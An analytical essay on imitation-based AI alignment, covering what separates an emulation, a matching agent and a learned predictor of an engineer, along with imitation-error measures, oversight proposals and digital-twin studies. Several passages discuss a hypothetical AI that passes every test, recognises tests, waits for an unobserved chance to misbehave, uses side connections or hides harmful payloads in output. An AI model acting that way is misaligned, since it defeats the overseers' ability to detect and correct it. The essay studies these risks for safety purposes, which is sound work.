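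If an emulation is conscious, 100,000 person-years of thinking are also 100,000 person-years of experience. Much of that experience could be unpleasant, and people reading the copies' messages might never know.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company erases her memories, rolls her back to earlier states, and makes short-lived copies of her to solve parts of a problem. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she will do. For many office tasks, it makes her believe she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. Bradley and Saad argue that treating a human this way would be grossly wrong. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings, and that developers should wait until they have resolved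 these problems.

Emma's makers do much of this to change her values, which should be unnecessary with a copy of a trusted engineer. But some of their methods would also keep the engineer's copy accurate and safe. Deceiving the copy lets it answer the site manager as she would, staged tests show what it does with power, and resets stop its values from drifting. If the copy is a subject with interests of its own, its owners may have to treat it worse to make it safer. The engineer could agree to all this before the scan, and the copy would remember agreeing, but she wouldn't have known what it would be like.

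A functionalist can argue that an exact imitator of a person must have a mind like hers. People might ask it anything, including how the coffee tastes or why a remark hurt, and no machine could store all the answers in advance, so the imitator has to work them out. To get them right every time, it needs parts that play the roles of her memories, beliefs and moods, and that affect one another as those do. According to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, a machine with such parts has her mental states.

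In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gives a counterexample to the idea that the right behaviour guarantees a mind. He imagines programmers who list every conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. They might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with the whole exchange so far. If the list also recorded how likely Aunt Bertha was to give each reply, the machine would meet the definition of a perfect imitator for that hour. Yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. Block was writing about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, but a machine without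 thoughts also seems unlikely to have interests.

Nobody could build Block's machine. He roughly estimates that it would need $10^{1500}$ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair reply to someone offering a definition, but not to someone who says that any imitator people could actually build would have to work out its answers. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) goes further and argues that no memorizing machine can pass the Turing test, in which a judge compares a machine's conversation with a person's. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies to Block that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. That reply doesn't apply to a perfect imitator of the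 engineer, which by definition uses language just as she does.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky asked where the table came from. The obvious answer, he wrote, is that someone ran a model of a human brain on every possible input and wrote down the results. This would have created a vast number of people, some of them in extreme pain and most of them mad. The finished table would be like a mobile phone, which can talk about consciousness because there is a conscious person at the other end. He thought that a table that matched a person by chance would not be conscious. So Yudkowsky and Block agree that a machine's outputs aren't enough to tell whether it has a mind. But if Yudkowsky is right, replacing an emulation with a table would not avoid the suffering, because making the table would already have caused it.

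Block also described a machine that doesn't need such a table. It starts with the position and velocity of every particle in someone's body and calculates how they all move. He thought that when the person was doing philosophy, the machine would only be calculating trajectories that mimicked someone doing philosophy, though he admitted that this point takes some discussion. A functionalist could answer that the simulated particles make up simulated neurons, which affect one another as the real ones do. This disagreement is more relevant to an emulation of the engineer than the lookup table is, and no known experiment would resolve it.

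A learned imitator is harder to judge. It can't store every answer, but nobody has shown that it needs parts corresponding to the engineer's beliefs and moods, since a quite different method might predict her equally well. Asking the machine whether it minds being switched off won't help either, because a perfect imitator is as likely as the engineer to say yes, whether or not it minds.

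## Judging whether the imitator is trying to imitate

If the site manager asks the machine what it is trying to do, it will probably give the engineer's answer, that it is trying to make sure the bracket holds. It gives this answer whether it cares about the bracket, cares only about matching the engineer, or cares about nothing.

If the imitator were a copy of the engineer's brain, the answer would even be true. The engineer matches her own behaviour perfectly without trying to imitate herself, because she is just trying to finish her work. An emulation that shares her motives is trying to finish her work too, and may not know that it is a copy. So the machine most like her, in its motives as well as its behaviour, doesn't aim to imitate her, and any machine that does aim to imitate her differs from her in at least that respect.

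People can try to imitate themselves, but they seldom do. Suppose the engineer comes in with a hangover and hopes nobody will notice. She reads a request and asks herself what she would normally say, rather than whether the bracket will hold. Usually both questions lead to the same reply. But suppose she realizes that she has been overestimating for years how much load a certain bolt can take. She would correct the figure if she wanted the bracket to hold, but if she only wanted to pass for her usual self, she would repeat it, because a sudden correction might draw attention.

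The emulation therefore doesn't fit Yudkowsky's definition of an imitation-based agent well. His definition distinguishes such agents from ones that observe, predict and act, but a copy of the engineer's brain does all three, as she does.

### Three machines that give the same answers

Three machines could each match the engineer perfectly over an eight-hour day at the terminal. The first is an emulation with her goals. The second, the matching agent, has the goal of matching her and chooses each output to do so. The third, the predictor, is a learned imitator with no goal at all. Its outputs match hers because training repeatedly adjusted it and kept the changes that brought them closer to hers. It isn't trying to match her, just as a bracket that a designer picked as the strongest of a hundred isn't trying to hold up a pump.

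If a client sends a report that would change the engineer's mind, all three machines respond as she would, because the report is part of the history they have to match. They can differ only when something changes her mind without reaching the terminal. For example, she might read at home that a certain weld fails in the cold and refuse to approve it from then on.

The emulation still approves the weld because it comes from a scan made before the engineer read the report. If it read the report, it would change its mind for the same reasons she did. If the matching agent's goal refers to the engineer as she is now, it will stop approving the weld once it hears that she has changed her mind, even if the report was wrong. If its goal refers to her as she was on the day of the scan, the news makes no difference. The predictor goes on approving the weld until someone retrains it on her newer replies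 or something at the terminal makes a refusal more likely.

Suppose the owners stop rewarding the machines for matching her. The emulation carries on because it never worked for that reward, though it might stop if it learned that nobody was paying it. The matching agent carries on if matching is really its goal. A machine that matched her only to get the reward would have no further reason to do so. Until then, nobody could have distinguished it from the matching agent by reading its answers. The predictor also carries on, because nothing in it was pursuing the reward. If the owners resume training with a different reward, the predictor will change to fit that one.

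Finally, suppose a technician leaves the machines connected to the workshop crane. The emulation does what the engineer would do if she found the connection. She would probably report it, but she might use the crane first if a load were about to fall on someone. If the matching agent's goal covers everything the machine does, it works out what she would do with the crane and does that. If its goal covers only the text on the screen, it can use any other connection to help it get the text right. It might read her private mail to prepare for tomorrow's requests, or try to make her easier to predict. The predictor leaves the crane alone, because no part of it evaluates what using the crane would achieve.

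### Where the optimizing comes from

In an online exchange in 2022, Christiano distinguished two ways an imitator could contain an optimizer, a system that searches for whatever best serves some objective. An optimizer *upstream* of the imitation produces it as a means to its objective. An optimizer *downstream* of the imitation optimizes because the person it copies does.

The emulation is a downstream optimizer. It looks for a better bracket because she does, and an emulation of someone who never planned would not plan either. The matching agent is an upstream optimizer, since it searches for outputs that match hers and thinks about brackets only because she does. A machine that matches her only as a means of staying switched on is also an upstream optimizer.

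The predictor is harder to classify. By assumption it has no upstream optimizer, because the training that shaped it is over. But if it gets her answers by working through something like her planning, it contains a downstream optimizer. Christiano thought the language models of the time strongly resembled this case, because it was much easier to get them to optimize by having them imitate a person who was optimizing than by making them solve a hard problem to predict what a person would do. Developers have since trained models much more heavily on results, so his observation may not hold for current ones.

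A predictor may also need to do its own planning as the tasks get longer. Recognizing familiar patterns might be enough to predict her reply to a question that takes her a minute. But to predict a design that would take her two weeks, the machine has to decide which lines of thought are worth pursuing, because it cannot follow them all. That requires it to plan about as well as she does, though not necessarily by the same steps. Some alignment researchers worry about a predictor that plans well but is mediocre at working out the person's goals.

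For example, suppose the engineer wants her brackets to be light, but the machine has learned to plan as if she wanted them to be cheap. Among steel brackets of the same type, the lightest is often the cheapest, so her record may fit both goals equally well. The mistake shows only when a client offers to pay for titanium, which is lighter than steel but more expensive.

Christiano said that most real systems would be messier than either extreme. One participant thought the distinction was needlessly confusing, because an imitation of an optimizer is still an optimizer. Another preferred to classify systems by how they generalize or by how simple their goals are. In a separate discussion, someone pointed out that a successful imitation of a human *should* contain an optimizer, though a weak, cautious and rather lazy one, as humans are.

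Both kinds of machine contain optimizers, but the distinction still helps to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations. The emulation's decision about titanium depends on its beliefs about brackets, while the matching agent's depends on its beliefs about the person it is trying to match.

### When the aims make a difference

If a machine matched the engineer's behavior in every possible situation and had no other way to affect the world, its aims would make no difference to anyone else. A machine that hated her would be as safe as she is, because whenever it had a chance to act on its hatred, it would do what she would do. No test could reveal the hatred, since the machine would match her in the test as well. It isn't clear that "hatred" is the right word for something that could never affect what the machine does.

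Real imitators match over a limited range at best. Let $q$ be the probability that something happens during the day that takes the machine outside its range. Up to that moment, every transcript is as likely with the machine as with her. If people believe the same thing about who is answering, and the output channel is the machine's only route to the world, then for any event $E$

$$|P_M(E) - P_H(E)| \le q.$$

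The machine's aims can therefore change the probability of any outcome by at most the probability that it leaves its range. If it leaves its range on one day in a thousand, the limit is 0.1 percentage points for a single day. Over 250 working days, the chance that it leaves at least once is about 22 per cent, so the limit rises to about 22 percentage points.

A machine with bad aims can't use the terminal to make such a moment more likely than the engineer would, because it would have to behave differently from her while still inside its range. It has to wait, but the wait may be short, because owners who like its answers will probably give it new work.

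More testing would help expose some of these aims. In an earlier discussion, Christiano described goals that happen to produce the wanted behaviour in training, as the goal of cheap brackets does. He thought such goals were the more likely problem but also a much easier one, because people could test the machine in a wider range of situations. For example, a request for titanium brackets would expose the goal of cheap brackets.

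He was more worried about a machine that behaves well because good behaviour helps it survive. Such a machine has a reason to pass every test and then look for the first chance to misbehave without anyone noticing. (Christiano also used "upstream" and "downstream" there, but for where the *goal* lies. The machine that matches in order to survive was "downstream" in that discussion, though it is upstream in his later sense.)

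*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues that, beyond some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would all score well in training, since scoring well helps an AI keep its influence. Whether training tends to produce such motives is a separate question. But if the argument is right, a perfect record of imitation is weak evidence about whether an AI is trying to imitate or has some other motive.

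### Two accounts of trying

It isn't obvious what determines what a machine is trying to do. On one account, it depends on how the machine is disposed to behave. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. He thought that if these predictions are reliable across many situations, the thing really does have those beliefs and desires. One of his examples was a chess computer, since the practical way to play against it is to assume that it wants to win.

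If we apply the intentional stance to a day at the terminal, we attribute the same aim to all three machines. The easiest way to predict what any of them will say about a bracket is to assume that the machine wants the bracket to hold. We could assume instead that it wants to match the engineer, but then we would have to predict what she would say by assuming that *she* wants the bracket to hold, so the extra step adds nothing. Judged by that day alone, then, none of the machines is trying to imitate anyone.

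The matching agent stands out only when we also consider what the machines would do in other circumstances. Write $\theta$ for the engineer's dispositions and $z$ for things that would not change her answers, such as whether the machine gets a reward for matching her. A dispositional test for only imitating is that

$$P_M(a \mid h, \theta, z) = P_\theta(a \mid h)$$

for every output, every history in the range, and every $\theta$ and $z$ that the test covers. Here $P_\theta$ gives the odds of each reply from an engineer with those dispositions. The machine's answers have to change when hers would, and must not change when only $z$ does.

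The emulation can pass this test if $\theta$ means her dispositions on the day of the scan. If she had been more cautious that day, her copy would be more cautious now. The emulation can therefore count as only imitating her by this test, even though it isn't *trying* to. If $\theta$ means her dispositions today, the emulation fails as soon as she changes her mind about the weld.

Under the other account, which is mechanistic, a system is trying to achieve something if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analysed learned models that are themselves optimizers and introduced the term "mesa-optimization". By this standard, a machine is trying only to imitate if its sole objective is to match the engineer.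 This is true of the matching agent but not of the emulation, which searches for good brackets. A predictor that contains no such search isn't trying to do anything, on this account.

The mechanistic account can separate the three machines even when they never behave differently. It also avoids attributing aims to Block's machine, which only looks up its replies in a list. But it requires someone to find an objective inside a large network and work out what it refers to. If we applied it strictly to the engineer, we might find nothing in her neurons that looked like an explicit objective, and conclude that she wasn't trying to do anything either.

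We also can't infer a model's objective from its training task. Yudkowsky has argued that predicting human text is harder than being human, and that it would be surprising if text predictors ended up thinking as humans do. He compared this to predicting how someone will chip a flint handaxe, which doesn't require behaving much like a handaxe. A critic replied that this argument describes the task but leaves open whether the trained model is a predictor or an imitator.

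Even if we found an objective, it might be to imitate something slightly different from the engineer. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano considers an AI that imitates records of what someone would do if they were trying to be nice. He expects it eventually to learn to imitate the physical process that produces the records instead of acquiring a general habit of niceness. At the terminal, that process includes the logging software. If the software cuts off every reply at 2,000 characters, a machine that matches the records will stop there too, even mid-sentence, instead of finishing the sentence as the engineer would.

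### Uncertainty about what she wants

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that an imitator can be less goal-directed than the person it imitates. He imagined an assistant that pursues a goal because he does and switches goals when he does. It seemed to him that the assistant had been directed at "whatever goal Rohin has" all along, rather than at the first goal. He expected it to lack some of the subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as gathering resources or staying switched on.

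A commenter asked what would make the assistant switch goals. If Shah meant a system that had finished training, the commenter said, it would probably keep pursuing the old goal unless it had also learned to imitate whatever process led him to change his mind. Shah agreed, and said he had been thinking of a system that keeps learning from the human. The commenter then asked whether that system would be just as goal-directed as the human, since it would pursue goals whenever the human did.

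Shah thought not. He said it might be true of a perfect imitation, but a real system would be uncertain about what the human was going to do. It would gather resources in the ways it had seen the human gather them. It would take a new resource only if it was confident enough that the human would, and otherwise it might look for more evidence. This assumed that the imitator could learn more by watching the human or asking questions. Imitators trained by the methods of the time would instead extrapolate, so they might take the resource, leave it alone, or burn it so that nobody else could have it.

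He cited the off-switch game, a simple model of why uncertainty can make a machine accept human control. Suppose an assistant that wants what the engineer wants is thinking of ordering spare steel. It gives a probability of 0.6 that the order is worth 10 to her and a probability of 0.4 that it is worth −10. If it orders the steel at once, the average result is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2.$$

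If it lets her stop the order, and she does so only when the order would be bad for her, the average is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. So the assistant has a reason to let her stop it. If the assistant were certain that she wanted the steel, both options would be worth 10 and it would have no such reason.

A perfect imitator already has exactly the right odds for everything she might do, so it can't act less driven than she does at the terminal. It is as likely as she is to order the steel without asking. An imitator that stops to ask when she wouldn't may be safer, but it is then not imitating her. The owners could keep these questions out of the imitation by having the machine ask her through a separate channel before it answers the client. The model also assumes that the machine wants what is good for her. A machine that only wanted to match her would ask about the steel to find out what she would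 do, even if doing it would be bad for her.

### Conditions for only imitating

Since a machine can copy the engineer without trying to, and can try to copy her while doing other things as well, a useful definition of "only imitating" shouldn't rest on the word "trying". The following conditions apply to a machine that imitates her over a stated range:

1. Its owners have specified whom it copies. They have to choose between the engineer on a particular date and the engineer as she is now, and between her and the records of her. They can then check cases in which these differ, such as the replies that the logging software cuts off.

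2. Within the range, its output probabilities equal hers. The owners can estimate this by giving both of them new requests and scoring the machine on her replies.

3. Its outputs don't depend on anything that would leave hers unchanged. To check this, the owners can change the reward, or the apparent chance that someone is watching, and see whether the odds of each reply move.

4. It doesn't use any route except the output channel to affect the world. The owners can remove other connections and monitor the ones they cannot remove. They can also leave a fake crane control within reach and see whether the machine uses it.

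5. Nothing inside it chooses outputs for any purpose except to match her, or to serve purposes that it copied from her. Someone has to examine its internal workings to check this, and nobody can yet do so reliably for a large network.

A machine that met all five conditions would still lie to the site manager as often as she would.

The predictor isn't trying to imitate anyone, but it meets the last three conditions most easily if it really has no goals. The emulation could fail the third condition if it learned that it was a copy, because a threat to delete it would matter to the copy but not to her. It would fail the fourth if it found a way to make a phone call and she was the sort of person who would use it. The matching agent is the only one of the three that is trying to imitate her, but it fails the fourth condition if its goal covers only the text on the screen and using another connection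 would help it achieve that goal.

The owners can test the first four conditions without looking inside the machine. But a machine that matched her only to stay switched on could pass those tests if it recognized them as tests, so the owners also need a way to check the fifth condition.

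## Setting how close the imitation must be

No real machine will have exactly the engineer's output probabilities, so its owners have to decide how large a gap to accept. They also have to decide how to measure the gap, which is harder, because a machine can be very close to her by one measure and still be useless or dangerous.

### When the closest match is a failure

In Christiano's block-stacking example, on Arbital, a person stacks some blocks in about three seconds on 95 per cent of attempts. On the other 5 per cent, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot can't stack that fast, but it can either stack the blocks in ten seconds or fail almost exactly as the person does. Which mixture of slow successes and failures imitates the person best?

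A common way to measure the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a machine $M$ and a person $H$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,H) = \sum_x P_M(x)\,\ln\frac{P_M(x)}{P_H(x)},$$

where $x$ runs over everything that might happen. It is zero if the probabilities are equal, and it grows as the machine does more of what the person rarely does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

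A robot that always fails does with probability 1 what the person does with probability 0.05, so the divergence is $\ln(1/0.05) = \ln 20$, or about 3 nats. If a robot succeeds slowly even once in a million attempts, it does something the person never does, so the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The robot that never stacks the blocks is therefore the best imitator by this measure.

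Other measures don't help much. If the person and the robot each make one attempt, the chance that they do the same thing is 0.05 times the robot's failure rate, so it is highest when the robot always fails. Christiano adds that constant failure makes the two hardest to tell apart. That is true, but any robot that fails on at least 5 per cent of attempts is equally hard to tell from the person. An observer who sees one attempt, with even odds on who made it, can guess correctly 97.5 per cent of the time against any of these robots. So this measure favours neither constant failure nor success.

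The owners want the robot to stack the blocks successfully and slowly, which the person never does. They could get this by leaving time out of the comparison, since the robot could then match the person exactly. But they can't always ignore time. A crane operator who asks whether to stop needs the answer immediately, so an answer that comes twenty minutes late has to count as different. Someone has to decide which differences matter for each task, and they can't work that out from a record of the person's behaviour.

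Christiano saw no easy and principled solution. His fallback was to have the machine either maximize a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour, or infer the person's goal and pursue that. He called this sensible but hoped to avoid it, because a machine that maximizes a score brings back the problems that imitation was supposed to remove.

The engineer's imitator could fail in the same way. Suppose she does a fatigue calculation for nineteen of every twenty crane brackets and forgets it for the other one. If the machine can do only a cruder calculation that she would never use, it matches her most closely by skipping the calculation every time.

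### What each measure guarantees

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the machine and the person give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H) = \max_E \left|P_M(E) - P_H(E)\right| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P_M(x) - P_H(x)\right|.$$

If the distance over a whole day is 0.01, replacing the engineer with the machine changes the probability of any event that day by at most one percentage point. She catches the cracked weld 90% of the time, so the machine will catch it at least 89% of the time. The bound is much less reassuring about disasters. If on one day in a billion she would approve a bracket that kills someone, the machine might do so on one day in a hundred.

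KL divergence is stricter about rare events because it depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Stricter still is a limit on the ratio itself, $P_M(x)/P_H(x)$, known as the likelihood ratio. If no transcript is more than 1.01 times as likely with the machine as with her, then no event is either, however rare, and the machine never does anything that she would never do. For the bracket that kills someone, the three limits compare as follows:

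| Limit on the gap over a day | How likely the one-in-a-billion disaster could become |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | about 1 in 100 |
| KL divergence of 0.01 nats, machine from person | about 1 in 1,260 |
| Likelihood ratio of at most 1.01 | 1.01 in a billion |

KL divergence also depends on whether the person or the machine comes first. The logarithmic score used to train learned imitators rewards a low $\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M)$, which puts the person first. Suppose a machine behaves just as the engineer would 99 per cent of the time and does something she would never do the other 1 per cent. Then $\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M)$ is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats, but $\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,H)$ is infinite. A machine can therefore get a nearly perfect training score and still do something she would never do in one of every hundred replies.

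For safety, the owners would want the limit on the likelihood ratio, but they can't confirm it by watching. If they see no disaster in $N$ days, they can be 95 per cent confident that the daily rate of disasters is below about $3/N$. To show in this way that the rate is below one in a billion, they would have to watch for three billion days, or about eight million years.

### How small errors add up

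A tiny gap at each step can become a large one by the end. Suppose that the machine writes one word at a time, and that for every possible history the total variation distance between its next word and the engineer's is at most one in a million. We can then pair the two so that they choose the same word at each step except with a probability of one in a million. Over 100,000 words, the chance that they differ at least once is at most

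$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095.$$

Over 100,000 words, or 25 working days at 4,000 words a day, some event could therefore become almost ten percentage points more likely with the machine than with her. Limiting the likelihood ratio gives better protection against rare disasters. If the ratio is at most 1.000001 for each word, it is at most about 1.105 for the whole text, so the probability of the one-in-a-billion disaster rises to at most about 1.1 in a billion.

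This calculation assumed that the gap was small for every history, but training doesn't guarantee that. The imitator is trained on situations that the person got into, and its own mistakes can lead it into different ones. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) summarizes Ross and Bagnell's 2010 analysis of this problem. If the imitator errs at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per action in the person's situations, its expected number of errors over $T$ steps in its own situations can reach $T^2\varepsilon$.

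Suppose the machine sends 100 replies in a day, with an error rate of one in a thousand. If its mistakes had no further effects, it would average 0.1 mistakes a day. But suppose that whenever it makes a mistake, such as naming the wrong grade of steel, every later message that day builds on it and gets a wrong answer too. The average is then about 4.9 mistakes a day, within the limit of $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$.

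Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that lowers the limit to $T\varepsilon$ if the imitator can approximately recover from its mistakes. The machine often could, for example by correcting a wrong grade of steel in its next message, before the workshop has cut the plate.

### X and only X

The errors so far have been accidents. Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem concerns a machine that may have optimized its output for something extra, like the Rubik's Cube program that also sends mobile-phone signals. Developers can easily check that such a program solves the cubes (X), because they can run it on thousands of them and reward it for using few moves. Checking that nobody and nothing optimized it to do anything else as well (Y) is much harder, because they can't write a test for every Y, including those that haven't occurred to them. A careful team has to solve new problems before it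 starts training, while a careless team can start with the test for X alone. Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this kind would very plausibly add two years to a project.

Christiano described the cause differently, saying that training optimizes the agent only for X, but the resulting agent may itself optimize for Y, so its actions serve both. A commenter suggested that the problem was rewarding a single task. If the reward reflected how much people value everything that happens, the hidden signals would lower the program's score. The commenter admitted that such a reward would need an accurate model of all our values.

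Exact imitation needs no such model. If the engineer would never hide a transmitter in a program, her exact imitator won't either, and nobody has to list the Ys in advance. Yudkowsky said this bypassed the problem and was why he remained excited about Christiano's approach. But exactness is out of reach, so he asked how quickly the protection fades without it. He thought the answer depended on the kind of inexactness.

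Yudkowsky expected that requiring only a small distance between the machine's output and the person's would fail very quickly against a clever adversary. If the machine changes forty characters in a 10,000-character control script, the script is still 99.6 per cent the same, but forty characters may be enough to open an outside connection.

He was far more comfortable with a machine that behaves exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber", provided that this is the only difference and we know it for sure. A slightly duller engineer wouldn't hide a transmitter either. But she might word half her replies differently and miss more cracked welds, so by any of the measures above she could be much further from the original than the script with forty changed characters. She is safe because she has the same character as the original, and none of those measures is sensitive to that.

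He thought that requiring a machine only to pass a Turing test gives no protection. Passing means that people can't tell the machine from a human, which rules out only the Ys that people can detect. For the same reason, he didn't think a human inspector could make the output of an untrusted superintelligence safe.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he didn't find it plausible and wasn't relying on it. He expected his imitators to make many mistakes, and wanted to ensure that none came from optimizing for something harmful. He proposed two safeguards for this. One is informed oversight, in which a smarter agent examines the machine's reasoning, perhaps by sharing part of its network, and can tell when an action serves some Y. The other is reliability, which means finding the situations in which the machine would behave badly, or understanding it well enough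 to show that there are none. He said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

On this view, the owners should worry less about how much the machine differs from the engineer than about what causes the differences. The commenter who proposed the broader reward similarly distinguished disguised harmful plans from ordinary imperfections. If a person would never disguise a harmful plan, a very accurate copy could do so only through a gross error. That seems right for an emulation, since slight noise in a brain scan is unlikely to produce a working transmitter. It is less convincing for a learned imitator, which might have acquired aims of its own in training.

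### How many samples it takes to catch a cheat

Yudkowsky also estimated what it would take to catch a dishonest predictor by comparing it with real people. He imagined a large group of predictors, some honest and some not, and a rule that drops those that predict badly. A dishonest predictor can add harmful messages only by taking probability from other messages. Suppose it takes one millionth of their probability, evenly. In the huge bureaucracy of copies he had in mind, which exchange a quadrillion messages, a billion would then be harmful.

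Whenever the real person answers, the honest predictor has given that answer some probability $p$, and the dishonest one has given it $0.999999\,p$. After $N$ answers, the odds in favour of the honest predictor have grown by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 - 10^{-6}}\right)^N \approx e^{N/1{,}000{,}000}.$$

KL divergence, with the person's distribution first, is the average evidence that each answer gives against the dishonest predictor, here one millionth of a nat. To reach 1000 to 1, $N$ therefore has to be a million times $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 million. Each sample in this scheme was a person thinking for a day, so this would take 6.9 million days of work, or about 27,600 years at 250 days a year.

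If that predictor had been sending messages, it would have sent about seven harmful ones in the same number of tries. Detecting it statistically therefore takes at least as long as waiting for it to do harm.

Luck can double the number of samples needed. Some features of a person's answers are close to coin flips, such as whether she writes "yes" or "OK". Ten such flips can come out in 1,024 ways. If a million dishonest predictors each bet everything on one sequence, with the bets spread evenly over all the sequences, about a thousand of them will be right, and each of those will gain an advantage of about 1000 to 1 over an honest predictor. Cancelling that advantage takes another seven million samples, for a total of 14 million. Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether 14 million would be enough for the whole group or only for one dishonest predictor.

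Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. He called it a tricky maths problem but not a frightening one. He could be right if, for example, the dishonest predictor cheats on only one request in a million but always gives a harmful reply to that one. If the owners can find that request by comparing predictors, they can put it to the engineer and settle the matter with a single answer. But when the cheating is spread evenly over all requests, no request is more revealing than any other. Christiano had lost faith in large groups of predictors by then anyway, and had become more hopeful about verifying systems and looking inside them.

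### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues instead allow the learner to be inaccurate at first, as long as it asks for help when it might be wrong. Most earlier theory assumed that the learner could practise in a world that restarts. They wanted a guarantee for a world that never restarts. One of their examples is a sales representative who emails potential clients, because a relationship with a client can't be restarted.

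The learner starts with a list of possible models of the person and a weight for each. It updates the weights every time the person acts. At each step, it uses only the leading models, meaning those with at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all models ranked as high or higher. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the learner asks the person to choose.

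Suppose the three leading models of the engineer assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.75 to her approving a bracket, and the remaining probability in each case to her asking for the drawings. The learner approves with probability 0.6, asks for the drawings with probability 0.25, and defers to the engineer with the remaining 0.15. As the models' probabilities converge, it defers to her less often.

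The guarantees depend on two main assumptions. The true model of the person must be on the list, which may be infinite. For the results about events, the person and the world must also respond to an action the same way whether the learner or the person chose it. A site manager who sends the machine trick questions would break that condition.

If the true model starts with weight $w$, it remains among the leading models forever with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The learner may go on asking forever, but less and less often. If $\theta_t$ is the chance that it asks at step $t$, and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, then

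$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

While the true model stays among the leaders, the KL divergence between the distributions of events with the learner in charge and with the person in charge grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, so the average divergence per step shrinks towards zero. The learner comes first in this divergence, so doing things the person wouldn't is heavily penalized. If a bad event would be unlikely with the person in charge, the last theorem limits how likely it can be with the learner in charge.

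These limits are very loose. Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with 531,441 possible models of her. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which would have contained a real request, the learner asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the twenty runs. With the same settings, the right-hand side of the formula above is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The limit on bad events is above 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out, unless the person's own chance of causing the event is less than about $e^{-6 \times 10^{16}}$. The theorem proves that such a guarantee can exist, but a firm couldn't rely on these limits.

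The learner's rule directly gives a more useful limit. When the true model is among the leaders, the probability that the learner takes an action without asking is never higher than the probability that the person would take it. The learner can add to that probability only by asking her, in which case she chooses the action. At any step, an action is at most $1 + \theta_t$ times as likely as it would be with her, where $\theta_t$ is the chance of asking. This limits the likelihood ratio, which protects against rare disasters. If the chance of asking is never more than one in a thousand during a thousand-step day, no event becomes more than $1.001^{1000}$, or about 2.7, times as likely. The engineer has to be on call, and the limit fails if the true model drops out of the leaders.

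Cohen and colleagues accept that the list will often not include the true model, because a computer's model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They think it plausible, but don't prove, that the learner would still rarely cause a bad event if the best model on the list rarely does. The method also assumes that the learner can do whatever the person can, so it doesn't help Christiano's robot, which might know exactly how the person stacks blocks but be too slow to copy them.

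### How close copies of real people come

Researchers have started to measure how well language models imitate particular people. They usually give a model a large amount of information about one person, have it answer new questions as that person would, and call the result a digital twin. Most also ask the person the same questions again after a couple of weeks, because people's own answers vary somewhat and a twin can't be expected to match them perfectly.

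The best-known early study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for two hours, and they completed surveys and behavioural experiments. In the 2024 version, the simulated people reproduced answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85 per cent as accurately as the real people did two weeks later. The latest revision reports 69.4 per cent accuracy for simulations based on interviews alone and 72.8 per cent for those based on interviews and surveys. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Simulations given only facts such as age and sex already reached 60.4 per cent.

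Park and colleagues got the closest match, 75.2 per cent, by training a model on other participants' answers to the same questions. Surveys and interviews didn't help predict what people would do in economic games played for real money, where the simulated people remained too rational.

A twin can score close to the person's own consistency and still be far from a perfect imitator. A machine that always gave the engineer's most likely answer would match her earlier answers more often than she does herself, but only because it failed to reproduce how her answers vary.

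In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans and made the data public. Twins built from these answers reached 71.7 per cent accuracy on held-out questions, against 81.7 per cent for the people themselves. That is 88 per cent of the human figure, but random guessing scored 59.2 per cent, so the twins closed only a little over half the gap between guessing and human accuracy.

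Many of the twins' errors came from their being more sensible or better informed than the people they imitated. About 45 per cent of the people refused a hypothetical vaccine that had a 5 per cent chance of killing them but protected against a flu with a 10 per cent chance of doing so. Only 4 per cent of the twins refused it. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 per cent of the twins gave the correct number, 54. An imitator with the same habit would quietly correct the load that the engineer has been overestimating for years.

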